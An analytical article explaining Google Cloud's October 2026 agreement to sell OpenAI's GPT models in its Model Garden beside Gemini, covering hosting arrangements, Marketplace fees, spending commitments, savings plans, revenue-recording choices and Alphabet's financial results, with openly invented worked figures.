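# Why Google Cloud sells OpenAI's models alongside Gemini

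## Model Garden and the October 2026 agreement

Google Cloud is the division of Google that rents computers, storage and software to other organisations. It runs Model Garden, a catalogue of AI models that customers can use through their Google Cloud accounts. The catalogue includes Google's own Gemini models and models from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude. On 21 October 2026, Google Cloud and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI's frontier models would join the catalogue. Frontier models are among the most capable available at a given time, and OpenAI's are called GPT.

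Google's decision seems strange at first because Gemini and GPT do much the same work for much the same buyers. Both write code, answer questions about company documents, and power agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps). Each request a bank sends to GPT is one it doesn't send to Gemini. *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* (Hu, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the deal as one between two rivals, and *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) likewise describes Google as selling a competitor's models next to its own. Neither company has published the financial terms, so outsiders can't infer Google's reasons from the contract.

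### Three kinds of dealing between a cloud company and an AI company

Google Cloud is one of three hyperscalers, or very large cloud companies, along with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Their main business is renting out computing. Customers pay to use a cloud company's servers instead of buying and maintaining their own, store their data there, and use the company's tools to control who can see it. More recently, the hyperscalers have also started selling access to AI models. Customers mostly pay for these by the token, a small unit of text. Running a trained model to answer requests (inference) takes large numbers of specialised chips.

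An AI company can rent computing capacity from a cloud company. In July 2025 OpenAI, which was struggling to find enough capacity, added Google Cloud as a supplier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI taps Google Cloud to access much-needed GPUs for ChatGPT* (2025). It had relied on Azure alone until its relationship with Microsoft loosened. OpenAI rents the chips, runs its own model on them and sells the result under its own name. ChatGPT users don't need a Google Cloud account and have no reason to know whose data centre their answers come from.

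With hosting, by contrast, Google runs another company's model on its own machines and sells access to its customers. According to Google Cloud's documentation, an administrator at the customer first enables the model. The customer's software then sends each request to a Google address that contains the names of the model and its maker, and Google returns the answer. The customer doesn't set up any servers. For some models, it can reserve capacity for a fixed fee, and Google then serves its requests ahead of those from customers who pay as they go. Google also promises not to share prompts and responses with third parties, even for models made by other companies.

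Google can also mainly handle the billing while another company runs the model. On 22 October 2026, one day after the OpenAI announcement, Anthropic made generally available a version of Claude that it runs itself and Google bills for, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). Customers subscribe through Google Cloud Marketplace, Google's shop for other companies' software. They sign in with their Google Cloud credentials and pay on their Google invoice, but Anthropic processes their data. Google was already hosting Claude, so customers can now buy the same family of models from Google in two ways.

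Press reports often use "partnership" for three different arrangements. When Google rents out chips to OpenAI, it earns money however well or badly ChatGPT sells. When Google hosts a model, it collects the customer's payment and has to supply the machines for every request. When it only handles the sale, it collects the payment while the model's maker runs the service. OpenAI has rented from Google since 2025, and the October 2026 agreement is about selling OpenAI's models to Google's own customers.

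### How the catalogue grew

Model Garden began as a display of Google's own work. Google opened it to all customers in June 2023 as part of its AI development platform, then called Vertex AI. At the time, Google Cloud vice president June Yang promoted Model Garden's close ties to Google's research laboratories (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

That emphasis lasted less than three months. On 29 August 2023, at its annual cloud conference, Google announced that it would add Llama 2, from Facebook's parent company Meta, and Anthropic's Claude 2. Google said the catalogue had more than 100 models and tools. Bloomberg News' *Google To Add AI Models From Meta, Anthropic to Its Cloud Platform* (2023) described Google as wanting to be a one-stop shop while still trailing Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. According to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud Expands Vertex AI Platform With New Models and Upgrades*, Google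 only pre-announced Claude 2 that day, while Llama 2 arrived along with Meta's Code Llama and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon model.

That week, The Decoder's *Google expands cloud AI offering with Meta, Anthropic and PaLM update* argued that a cloud company does best by offering as many models as possible, plus one that nobody else has. Microsoft's exclusive was GPT, and Google's was PaLM, the model family it sold before Gemini. On that view, it made sense for Google to sell whichever other companies' models it could get, and GPT was the most obvious one it could not.

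The list of hosted models still grew. By September 2026 it included several models from the French company Mistral, the Grok models from Elon Musk's xAI, the Jamba models from AI21 Labs, and more than a dozen versions of Claude. In April 2026 Google folded Vertex AI into what it now calls the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, so competitors' models are now offered on a platform named after Gemini. The total in October 2026 was more than 200 models, according to the Google Cloud editor Morange in *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*. That figure includes Google's own models, other companies' closed models and openly available ones.

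### Why gpt-oss could come first

Model Garden included two lesser OpenAI models more than a year before the October 2026 agreement would have added GPT-6.

Those were gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B, which Google Cloud began to support in 2025. Knowing what a model physically is helps explain why Google could sell them but not OpenAI's best models.

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep them secret and let customers send requests and receive answers. Fortune (2025) used Google as an example of both practices, since it keeps Gemini's weights secret but also releases Gemma, a smaller open-weight family.

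OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models with open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, modify and sell them without paying a royalty. Google therefore needed no special permission to offer them. According to Google Cloud's *OpenAI models*, customers can have Google run the models or deploy them on machines they rent. Both models are fairly modest. Google describes the larger one as close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's small reasoning models, on core reasoning tests, and it fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

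Google had no right to sell its customers OpenAI's leading models, because OpenAI had not published their weights and Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI could still rent chips from other companies, and from mid-2025 Google supplied computers for ChatGPT while this restriction was in place.

Microsoft announced the change on 27 April 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reports that, under the revised terms, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence and OpenAI may offer its products through other clouds. Microsoft also remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, as OpenAI repeated in October. AWS announced a limited preview of OpenAI models on 28 April, and Google's announcement came almost six months later. By then, AWS customers had general access to GPT-6 Astra, as AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra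 is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records. The end of exclusivity explains why Google could start selling GPT in 2026, but not why it wanted to.

### What the companies agreed to offer

Google listed three models. GPT-6 Astra is for demanding work in coding, research and the professions, and for operating a computer on the user's behalf. Google described GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a lower cost, and GPT-6 Luna as a fast, cheap model for everyday tasks. The version numbers differ because OpenAI had pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the top model on the list was still version 6.0.

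The three models went into a private preview, which gives selected business customers early access. EconoTimes reported that participants may use the preview for development and internal testing but not in production, where systems do live work. For example, a retailer with access could build a customer-service assistant on GPT-6 Astra and test it with its own staff, but could not offer it to shoppers.

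The agreement also covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers still use Codex on their own computers, through the desktop application or the command line, and connect it to Google's platform. Google Cloud then processes the requests to the model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*). A company that already keeps its code and access rules in Google Cloud can therefore send its code through one fewer outside supplier.

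Customers buy the models through Google Cloud Marketplace, and the charges appear on their usual Google invoice. According to *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026), purchases also count toward any amount a customer has already contracted to spend with Google Cloud.

Google promises that prompts, accompanying material and the models' answers will stay within boundaries the customer designates, and that it will not use any of this data to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind AI products. The OpenAI models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure behind isolated gateways, and customers get a usage log. OpenAI pitched these controls particularly at regulated industries. In October, Google still listed two protections that such buyers often ask for as "coming soon": zero data retention, under which the provider keeps nothing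 after answering a request, and Confidential Compute, Google's technology for protecting data while a machine is processing it.

The companies also plan to put OpenAI's models into Google's own products, though neither gave a date. Both named Google Antigravity, Google's environment for writing software with AI agents. OpenAI also named the Gemini Agent, and Google mentioned "Gemini for business". This goes further than a listing in Model Garden, where customers expect to find models from many companies, because someone who opens a product called Gemini has presumably already chosen Google's model. Antigravity at least has a precedent, since Google had added two Claude models to it by the end of October.

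### What remained unpublished

Digital Matters found no prices for the OpenAI models in the companies' statements as of 22 October, and no list of the regions in which Google would serve them. The companies have also not disclosed how they divide the revenue. Without the prices and the split, outsiders cannot work out how much Google keeps of each dollar a customer spends on GPT, or compare that with what it keeps of a dollar spent on Gemini.

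Neither company made clear who operates the serving system from day to day. Most of the evidence suggests hosting by Google. Google says that the models run on its infrastructure and that it processes the requests coming from Codex, and OpenAI speaks of "native access" for Google's customers. Anthropic, whose self-run Claude service launched the next day, put "Anthropic managed" in that product's name. But machines in Google's data centres could still run software that OpenAI's engineers control, without Google having access to OpenAI's weights. "Hosting" is the best available description, but it could be wrong in a way that affects who bears the costs.

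Google advertised the result without waiting for these details. Morange's October summary presents Google Cloud as the only hyperscaler with all three leading closed models (Gemini, Claude and GPT). That was premature for most customers, who could not yet get into the preview. Those who could were barred from using GPT in live systems.

OpenAI said on 21 October that general availability would come "in the coming weeks", but its frontier models were most likely still in private preview on Google Cloud in late November, almost five weeks later. The latest evidence is Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), which run to 23 November and contain no entry for the GPT models. The notes do list other companies' launches, including Grok 4.7, which entered preview on 30 September and became generally available on 27 October, and Claude Fable 5.2, which went straight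 to general availability on 9 November. A full launch of GPT-6 Astra would normally appear there too. This evidence is not strong, because the notes also omit the October preview, although they may cover only production updates and so exclude a preview closed to production use.

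## Customer choice, the reason Google and OpenAI give

Google and OpenAI both presented the deal as good for customers. Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, said a broad selection of models lets customers "choose the right model for any given job" and so get better quality at lower cost, according to *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden*. Pogorelec reports that Michael Gerstenhaber said customers can select and switch models by performance, response time and cost. Gerstenhaber is Google Cloud's vice president of product management for Gemini, which competes with OpenAI's models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, also mentioned choice but emphasized location more. He wanted OpenAI's best models and Codex to be available "where customers are already building".

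Kurian was already talking about choice in December 2023, when he was competing with OpenAI for customers. Google had just released Gemini to businesses, and a few weeks earlier OpenAI had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him within a week. "I think customers want choice," Kurian said in Axios' *Google Cloud CEO on Gemini's value for businesses*. He said many companies wanted to depend less on a single vendor such as OpenAI, and that Google had gained customers since the turmoil. OpenAI said it had not lost any customers.

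Between 2023 and 2026, the meaning of choice changed from having Google as an alternative to OpenAI to buying OpenAI's models from Google. Kurian hasn't contradicted himself, since he had also told Reuters before the deal that Google Cloud is an open platform and welcomes any model popular with developers, as Hu reports. But he would probably have praised choice whether or not Google sold GPT, so outsiders can learn little from the word about why Google made this deal.

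### The argument behind the statements

Neither company spelled out how a wish to offer choice leads to selling a rival's best models. The argument seems to be roughly this:

1. Businesses use AI models from several makers.
2. Many of them want OpenAI's.
3. They would rather not send their data to another supplier, or sign another contract, to get them.
4. If Google doesn't sell the model, some of their work will go to a company that does.

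Only the last step gives Google a motive, and it has the least evidence behind it.

Good counts of how many model makers each business buys from are hard to find. The closest are surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work with organisations of at least 100 employees. Its *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 68% of enterprises used Google Cloud or Gemini in production in September 2026, and 41% used OpenAI. Those shares add up to 109%, so at least 9% used both. If the two choices were independent, about 28% would have used both. However, "Google Cloud or Gemini" could include companies that rent Google's computers but don't use its models.

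Other VentureBeat surveys asked about orchestration platforms, the software that companies use to build and coordinate agents. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that the median enterprise runs three. This is only indirect evidence that companies use several makers' models, because one platform can call models from several makers and three platforms could all call GPT. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, gives more useful figures. Of 75 enterprises with OpenAI's agent-building tools, 23 did not treat them as their main platform. For Anthropic's tools, it was 28 of 45. Many companies evidently use one AI maker's tools while building mainly on another platform.

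The same data show plenty of demand for OpenAI. In August 2026, 33% of the 162 enterprises that named a main platform chose OpenAI's, 24% chose Google's and 11% chose Anthropic's. The ranking is uncertain, since Plumb's article of 20 August put Microsoft first. Still, OpenAI's tools were popular when Google could not yet offer its customers OpenAI's frontier models.

Most of the evidence that customers are reluctant to move data or add suppliers comes from people with something to sell. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said in April that customers had long wanted to run OpenAI's models where their applications and data already were. Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that many Google Cloud customers want OpenAI's models without moving their data. Yashodha Bhavnani, vice president of AI products at Box, which stores and manages documents for other businesses,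 said that using OpenAI's models through Google would let Box offer them with Google's security and compliance features. Box is only one company, commenting on a product launch, and it has a stronger reason than most to care about this because the documents belong to its customers and it has to tell them where their files go.

Customers' purchases are better evidence. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing showed that 47% of its 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, Hu reports. Anthropic also sells Claude directly, so these customers could have bought from Anthropic but chose a cloud company instead. The figure doesn't show why. Some may have cared about data controls, and others may just have had a cloud budget to use up.

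The remaining claim is that Google loses business when it lacks a model. Fried writes that the deal could capture business that might otherwise go to rival clouds. This is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement. AWS is the natural comparison because it began offering OpenAI's models in April, but neither Amazon nor OpenAI has said how much extra business resulted.

The argument is also partly at odds with itself, since companies that hate moving their data are unlikely to leave Google Cloud just because it lacks GPT. They would more likely keep their databases there and buy GPT from OpenAI, and Google would lose only the sale of the model. Google could lose more on new projects. A company that uses two clouds and is about to build an agent around GPT can put the whole project, including its storage and other software, on the cloud that sells the model. So the argument is probably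 sound for new work and much weaker for what customers already run on Google Cloud.

### An example from customer service

Pogorelec suggests a customer-service assistant that uses a fast, cheap model to sort incoming messages and a more capable one to investigate complex complaints. Suppose an electricity supplier keeps its billing records in Google Cloud and receives 10,000 messages a day. The cheap model reads them all, answers the routine ones and flags the 500 that involve, say, a disputed bill. For each of those, the supplier's software looks up the customer's payment history and sends it with the complaint to the stronger model, which drafts a reply.

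If the stronger model costs ten times as much per message (an invented ratio), sending it all 10,000 messages would cost as much as 100,000 cheap requests. With sorting, the supplier pays for 10,000 cheap requests and 500 expensive ones, the equivalent of 15,000 cheap requests, and saves 85%. Kurian presumably had this kind of saving in mind when he mentioned quality and lower costs together.

The supplier could get this saving with Gemini alone, though, because Gemini comes in several sizes, including a cheap model and a strong one. A second maker's model helps only if it does one of the two jobs better or more cheaply. If GPT-6 Astra settled more billing disputes than the best Gemini model, for example, the supplier could keep a small Gemini model for sorting and send the disputes to GPT. It would have to wait for the full launch to do this with real customers.

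Switching is also harder than Gerstenhaber's remarks might suggest, even though many companies have installed gateways that let an engineer change models by editing one line of code. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that in VentureBeat's October survey, 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year. Of those companies, 70% needed at least a few weeks of further engineering and 36% needed more than a month, while only 13% found the switch close to a configuration change. Companies often had to rework the application or go back to the old model.

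These results partly support Google, because nearly half of the companies wanted a different model enough to replace one. But a catalogue like Model Garden mostly saves purchasing work, and the supplier would still have to test GPT on old complaints and fix whatever broke.

### What Google adds to a direct purchase

The electricity supplier could have bought GPT from OpenAI all along. Its billing database would have stayed in Google Cloud either way, because the software copies only the relevant records into each request. "Without moving data" therefore refers to those copies. The main differences between the two routes are practical:

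| | Buying from OpenAI | Buying through Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and bill | A separate agreement and invoice | A Marketplace purchase on the existing Google invoice |
| Access control | Accounts and permissions set up with OpenAI | The permissions the company already uses in Google Cloud |
| Audit logs | OpenAI's records, kept apart from the company's Google logs | The same logging system as its other Google services |
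| Location of requests | OpenAI's service, outside the company's Google Cloud boundary | Inside the boundary the company has set |

OpenAI has its own controls for business customers, and they may be just as strict. But going through Google saves the supplier from running two sets of controls and keeping them consistent. When an employee leaves, for example, an administrator can remove their access to the billing records and to GPT in one system. The location of the computers may matter less than it seems. In 2025 OpenAI used the computers it rents from Google to run the service developers use to reach its models, EconoTimes reports, citing CNBC. A request sent to OpenAI could therefore end up in a Google data centre anyway, though OpenAI would be the company handling it.

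Google also offers a discount that OpenAI can't match on its own. Under its Flexible Savings Plans, a customer commits to a monthly sum and gets lower token prices on models from several companies, according to Pogorelec. The electricity supplier could sign up before it knew whether GPT or Gemini would handle its disputes, and keep the discount if it later switched. A discount from OpenAI would help only if the supplier ended up using GPT.

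The benefit depends on the buyer. A small start-up with no Google contract and no regulator to satisfy can open an OpenAI account. A bank may need months to approve a new supplier, and can skip some of that if it has already approved Google. When OpenAI (2026) announced a similar arrangement with the cloud company Oracle in June, it wrote that businesses often want to buy AI through purchasing and governance processes they already trust. Even so, Pogorelec notes that buyers must establish who can see company information, how the system records activity and what happens to data after each request.

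Buying a model through a cloud company can also mean getting fewer features. Digital Matters reports that the Claude service Anthropic runs itself has all the features Anthropic offers developers. This suggests that the version Google runs lacks some of them. Customers who buy GPT through Google may also have to wait for some features, though neither Google nor OpenAI has said so.

### Why Google would want to offer choice

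Even if customers benefit from choice, Google must also gain something by providing it, because companies often withhold useful things from customers when supplying them would help a competitor.

Google hinted at its own interest in customer choice two days after the OpenAI announcement. In *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, Gerstenhaber (2026) wrote that a wider range of ways to run Claude helps developers "consolidate AI workloads on Google Cloud", meaning move AI work there from other places. On this account, Google offers customers more choice of models so that they have less reason to choose another cloud. Gerstenhaber was writing about Claude, but the same reasoning fits GPT at least as well, since AWS and Azure were already selling it.

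It also helps explain Kurian's consistency, because more choice of models served Google in both 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Google had a new model and wanted companies to try it alongside OpenAI's. By 2026 it had a large catalogue and wanted companies to do all their AI work there.

Customers may not want to buy all their models through Google. Plumb found that enterprises run several orchestration platforms partly to avoid being locked in to one vendor, and partly because they don't fully trust vendors' security and permission systems. A company that buys Gemini, Claude and GPT through Google depends less on any one model maker but more on Google. If Google Cloud raised its prices or had an outage, all three models would be affected. Companies that worry about this will probably keep at least one other supplier, whatever Google adds to its catalogue.

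### What OpenAI gets from the deal

OpenAI wants more business customers, and Google Cloud already has contracts with many of them. Fried points out that OpenAI can now reach these companies without a separate relationship with each one. OpenAI likewise said that customers can use its models "within the environment where they already work". It had already made similar arrangements with AWS in April and with Oracle in June, where customers can spend credits they have already bought. Judging by Anthropic's 47%, this channel could become large. OpenAI probably gives up part of the price in return, since cloud companies usually take a cut of what they sell.

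But as Fried notes, distribution isn't enough, because OpenAI still has to persuade businesses to pick its models. Model Garden also offers Gemini and Claude, billed on the same invoice as GPT, and customers can test all three on the same complaints. Leone expects that once every cloud has the top models, the advantage will go to "whoever does the best job with a company's data, governance, and costs". That would favour the cloud companies, and OpenAI would still have to win each customer on GPT's performance and price.

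## What Google earns when a customer uses an OpenAI model

When a company uses GPT through Google Cloud, it pays Google, which presumably passes an undisclosed share to OpenAI. Google can earn money by keeping part of the model's price, by charging for the computing behind each answer, and by selling the databases, storage and security tools that an application also needs. Google has published some information about all three, but outsiders have to infer most of the amounts for GPT.

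### The Marketplace fee

OpenAI sells through Google Cloud's Marketplace, and Google publishes what it charges sellers there. Under its *Vendor Net Revenue Schedule* (2025), Google normally keeps 3% of the customer's payment and the seller gets the rest. For a new contract that the seller negotiates with one customer, Google's share falls to 2% if the contract is worth at least $1 million and to 1.5% if it is worth at least $10 million. In one of Google Cloud's worked examples, a three-year contract is worth $4.25 million, so Google would keep 2%, or $85,000.

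Customers who pay by the token usually don't commit to a total in advance. Google values such a contract at zero when it sets the fee, so the seller pays the full 3% even if the customer later spends millions of dollars. A seller can get a lower rate by having customers commit to a sum beforehand.

If OpenAI sold GPT on these terms, Google would keep $3 of every $100. But the schedule applies to "eligible partners", and Google hasn't said that OpenAI is one of them. OpenAI is also large enough to have negotiated its own contract.

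The schedule suggests that Google cares about more than the fee. Google charges only 1.5%, half the usual rate on a small contract, when a seller brings an existing customer into Marketplace and moves the software to Google Cloud from somewhere else. Google may be giving up some of the fee to win the computing work, although it offers the same rate when the software was already on Google Cloud.

### Payment for the computing

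Google says it runs the OpenAI models on its own infrastructure, so the agreement must cover the cost of chips and electricity. Google could keep a large share of each payment and cover these costs from it, or it could pass nearly everything on to OpenAI and charge OpenAI for the machines.

These two contracts can leave Google with the same amount. Suppose a customer spends $100 on GPT. Under a revenue share, Google might keep $40 and send OpenAI $60. Under a fee contract, Google might keep $3, send OpenAI $97, and then charge OpenAI $37 for computing. Either way, Google ends up with $40 and OpenAI with $60. If running the model costs Google $20, its profit is $20. All the figures except the 3% fee are invented, but the example shows why outsiders couldn't work out Google's profit even if they knew the published fee applied.

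The two contracts could still differ in who bears the risk. If OpenAI rents a fixed number of machines, Google gets its rent even when few customers choose GPT. If Google only takes a share of sales, it has to pay for machines that sit idle.

### Spending around the model

When a customer builds an application on Google Cloud, Google can charge for the services the application needs besides the model. The electricity supplier from the earlier example wants an assistant that investigates billing disputes, which would need a database of past payments, storage for earlier conversations, and ordinary computing to run the program that decides which records to look up.

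Kurian told investors in October that Gemini increases sales of other Google products because customers who build agents also buy computing, storage and databases, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). An agent built on GPT needs much the same services, so OpenAI's models probably increase those sales too.

How much money this brings in is much less clear. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Google Cloud's revenue as a single figure, which doesn't separate the storage and database sales that follow from AI use. Some of that spending would have happened anyway, such as the supplier's payments for its existing billing database. Income from hosting GPT should include only the supplier's spending on services it would otherwise buy from another company or not buy at all.

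### What a spending commitment changes

Many large customers agree to spend a set sum with a cloud company such as Google over a set period, usually in return for lower prices. Google subtracts each qualifying purchase from that sum. A customer that hasn't spent it all by the end of the period generally owes the difference.

In June 2025, Google began counting the full price of qualifying software bought through authorised resellers in Marketplace toward customers' spending commitments (SiliconANGLE, 2025). GPT purchases also count toward these commitments, but that doesn't by itself bring Google any new money.

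Suppose the electricity supplier has committed to spend $12 million over three years. It could start using $1 million of GPT in several situations:

- **The supplier was going to spend exactly $12 million, and GPT replaces $1 million of other Google services.** Google still collects $12 million, but now has to share some of it with OpenAI.
- **The supplier was going to use only $11 million of services.** It would have owed Google the last $1 million anyway. Google again collects $12 million, but now has to run GPT and pay OpenAI in return for money it would have received for nothing.
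- **The supplier needs $12 million of other services and adds GPT on top.** Google collects $13 million. The extra $1 million is a new sale, and it comes from the supplier's demand for GPT.

Drawdown can still affect where the supplier buys. If the supplier is $1 million short of its commitment to Google and spends $1 million on GPT through OpenAI, it still owes Google $1 million. If it buys GPT through Google, the spending counts toward what it already owes. Its finance department will probably prefer Google, even if its engineers have no preference.

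Google may benefit more when the contract ends. A supplier that bought GPT elsewhere would have used only $11 million of Google's services, and might cut its next commitment to that amount. If it had bought GPT through Google, it would have used the full $12 million and could reasonably commit to at least that much again. A supplier that added GPT on top of $12 million of other services would use up its commitment after about 33 months instead of 36, and might sign a larger contract early.

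Some evidence suggests that customers' AI spending grows quickly once they start. Haranas reports that customers who were using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses, in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending a year later. But that figure comes from Google, concerns its own models, and covers a year in which companies were spending more on AI generally. GPT was only in preview on Google Cloud in late 2026, so no customer could yet have renewed a contract because of it.

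### How Flexible Savings Plans work

Flexible Savings Plans are narrower than these commitments because the monthly sum a customer promises covers only Google's AI products and the models it sells. Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) reported the discounts in August, two months before the OpenAI announcement. Gerstenhaber said then that the discounts were meant to let businesses experiment more cheaply before they knew how widely employees would use AI.

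According to Google Cloud's *Flexible Savings Plans*, the discount is 10% for a one-year plan and 20% for three years. Suppose the supplier signs a one-year plan for $10,000 a month:

1. Each hour, Google checks what the supplier has used and applies the discount to eligible products.
2. This continues until the supplier reaches $10,000 for the month. After that, it pays the ordinary price.
3. If the supplier uses only $7,000, it still pays $10,000. It can't carry the remaining $3,000 into the next month.
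4. The supplier can't cancel, so it owes at least $120,000 over the year.

The plan can therefore cost more than it saves. The supplier saves money in a given month only if it uses more than 90% of its commitment, or more than 80% with the three-year discount, so a careful buyer would commit to somewhat less than it expects to use. Some purchases also count toward the plan but get no discount from it, including computing capacity reserved for three months or a year.

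The plan makes Google's AI revenue steadier and gives customers a reason to stay. If the supplier moves its dispute work to AWS, it pays AWS and may also waste part of its Google plan.

Pogorelec reports that GPT use will qualify for the plans, which also gives a clue about Google's terms with OpenAI. If GPT gets the full three-year discount, a customer would pay $80 for use listed at $100. If OpenAI still received $97, Google would pay out $17 more than it collected, before counting the cost of the chips. Most likely OpenAI accepts part of the discount, Google keeps much more than 3%, or OpenAI pays Google separately for computing. But GPT could also be one of the products that count toward a plan without getting the discount, in which case the plans would tell us little about the terms.

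### Following $100 of model spending

A simple example shows when Google gains from hosting GPT. A customer has $100 to spend on a model, and its choice can also affect where it buys databases, storage and other services. Three quantities matter:

- **g** is Google's profit when the customer spends the $100 on Gemini.
- **h** is Google's profit when the customer spends it on GPT through Google Cloud.
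- **a** is Google's profit on the surrounding services that would leave if the customer took the work to another cloud.

Suppose that g = 50, h = 20 and a = 30. Neither company has published the real numbers, but g is probably larger than h, because Google doesn't have to share the price of Gemini with another model maker. The figure for g excludes the large cost of training Gemini, because Google has already spent that money whether or not this customer buys.

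| Customer's choice | Profit on the model | Profit on surrounding services | Google's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini on Google Cloud | $50 (g) | $30 (a) | $80 |
| GPT on Google Cloud | $20 (h) | $30 (a) | $50 |
| GPT on another cloud | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the customer would otherwise have used Gemini, selling them GPT lowers Google's profit by g − h, or $30, from $80 to $50. The surrounding services don't affect this loss, because the customer buys them from Google either way.

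If the customer would otherwise have used GPT on another cloud, Google gains h + a, or $50. So a sale can help or hurt Google depending on what the customer would have done without it, and the overall result depends on how many customers are in each group. The example also assumes that Google has enough chips to serve everyone.

The value of a will vary a lot between customers. If the electricity supplier would keep all its other systems with Google anyway, a would be zero, and hosting GPT would earn Google only $20. For an entirely new project, a could be much more than $30.

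The assumed h could also be too high. The earlier split gave Google a 50% profit margin, because it received $40 and spent half of that on running the model. Google Cloud's average operating margin was 36.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). At that margin, Google would make about $14 on the $40, and winning the customer from another cloud would be worth about $44 instead of $50. Google could even lose money on GPT and still profit overall. If h were −10 and a were 30, it would gain $20 from a customer who would otherwise have left.

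Google may earn a little even when a customer buys GPT directly from OpenAI, because OpenAI rents computers from Google. It would earn nothing if the customer bought GPT through AWS and AWS ran the model on its own machines.

### Why the same sale can look large or small

Even if GPT sells well on Google Cloud, this may not be obvious from Alphabet's accounts. A company that sells another company's product records the sale in one of two ways. If it controls the product before the customer gets it, it is the "principal" and records the full price as revenue (gross recording). If it only arranges the sale, it is an "agent" and records just its own share (net recording).

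With the invented split from before, $100 of GPT would look like this:

| | Gross recording | Net recording |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $100 | $40 |
| Payment to OpenAI, recorded as a cost | $60 | none |
| Cost of running the model | $20 | $20 |
| Profit | $20 | $20 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 20% | 50% |

Google makes the same $20 either way. Recording GPT sales gross would add more revenue but pull Google Cloud's margin down from 36.2%, while recording them net would add less revenue and push the margin up. An investor who looked only at revenue growth or only at the margin could badly misjudge how well the deal was going.

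Alphabet uses both methods elsewhere in its business. According to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, it generally records ads on partner websites gross because it controls the advertising space before selling it, is mainly responsible to the advertiser and has some say over the price. It records app sales in Google Play net because it connects developers with buyers and earns a service fee.

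The notes on Google Cloud don't give a rule for other companies' models, and the evidence on GPT is mixed. Customers buy it in a shop for other companies' products, similar to Google Play. In some countries, Marketplace sellers also appoint Google as their payment agent under their agreement with Google Cloud, although that doesn't settle the accounting question. But Google also runs GPT on its own machines and makes promises about customers' data, which is more than a shop normally does. Knowing who sets the price would help settle the question, but the companies haven't said.

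The choice could also make commitments confusing to follow. If Alphabet records the revenue net, a customer might use up $100 of its commitment on GPT while Alphabet records only $40 of revenue.

### The size of Google Cloud's business

Google Cloud was growing quickly before the agreement. Its revenue passed $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). It reached $24.8 billion in the second quarter, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported year-on-year growth of 82% in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). In the third quarter, revenue was $30.71 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion over the same period, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

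None of this growth came from the October agreement, which was announced three weeks after the third quarter ended on 30 September. Haranas reports that Kurian told investors that sales of TPU systems, which Google now also installs in customers' own data centres, contributed meaningfully to growth, so some of it didn't come from selling models. Fourth-quarter results probably won't show much about GPT either if most customers spend the quarter waiting for access.

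Alphabet also reports a backlog of contracted sales that it hasn't yet recorded as revenue. At the end of 2025, the backlog was $242.8 billion, most of it for Google Cloud, and Alphabet expected to record just over half within two years. By the end of September 2026, it had grown to $567.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). About 3% of that was a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. If GPT leads customers to sign larger commitments, the backlog could rise before revenue does, but it is now so large that outsiders would struggle to see the effect.

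Alphabet is spending more cash than it brings in. Gerut reports that its capital spending, largely on data centres and equipment, reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, up from $24 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending, was negative $9.1 billion, compared with negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter. These figures cover all of Alphabet, including Search and YouTube. The company expects capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027.

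Alphabet has already contracted for much of its future spending. Rijo counts $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that haven't started yet. Alphabet will have to pay for these whether customers prefer Gemini or GPT, which gives it a reason to want dependable income from both.

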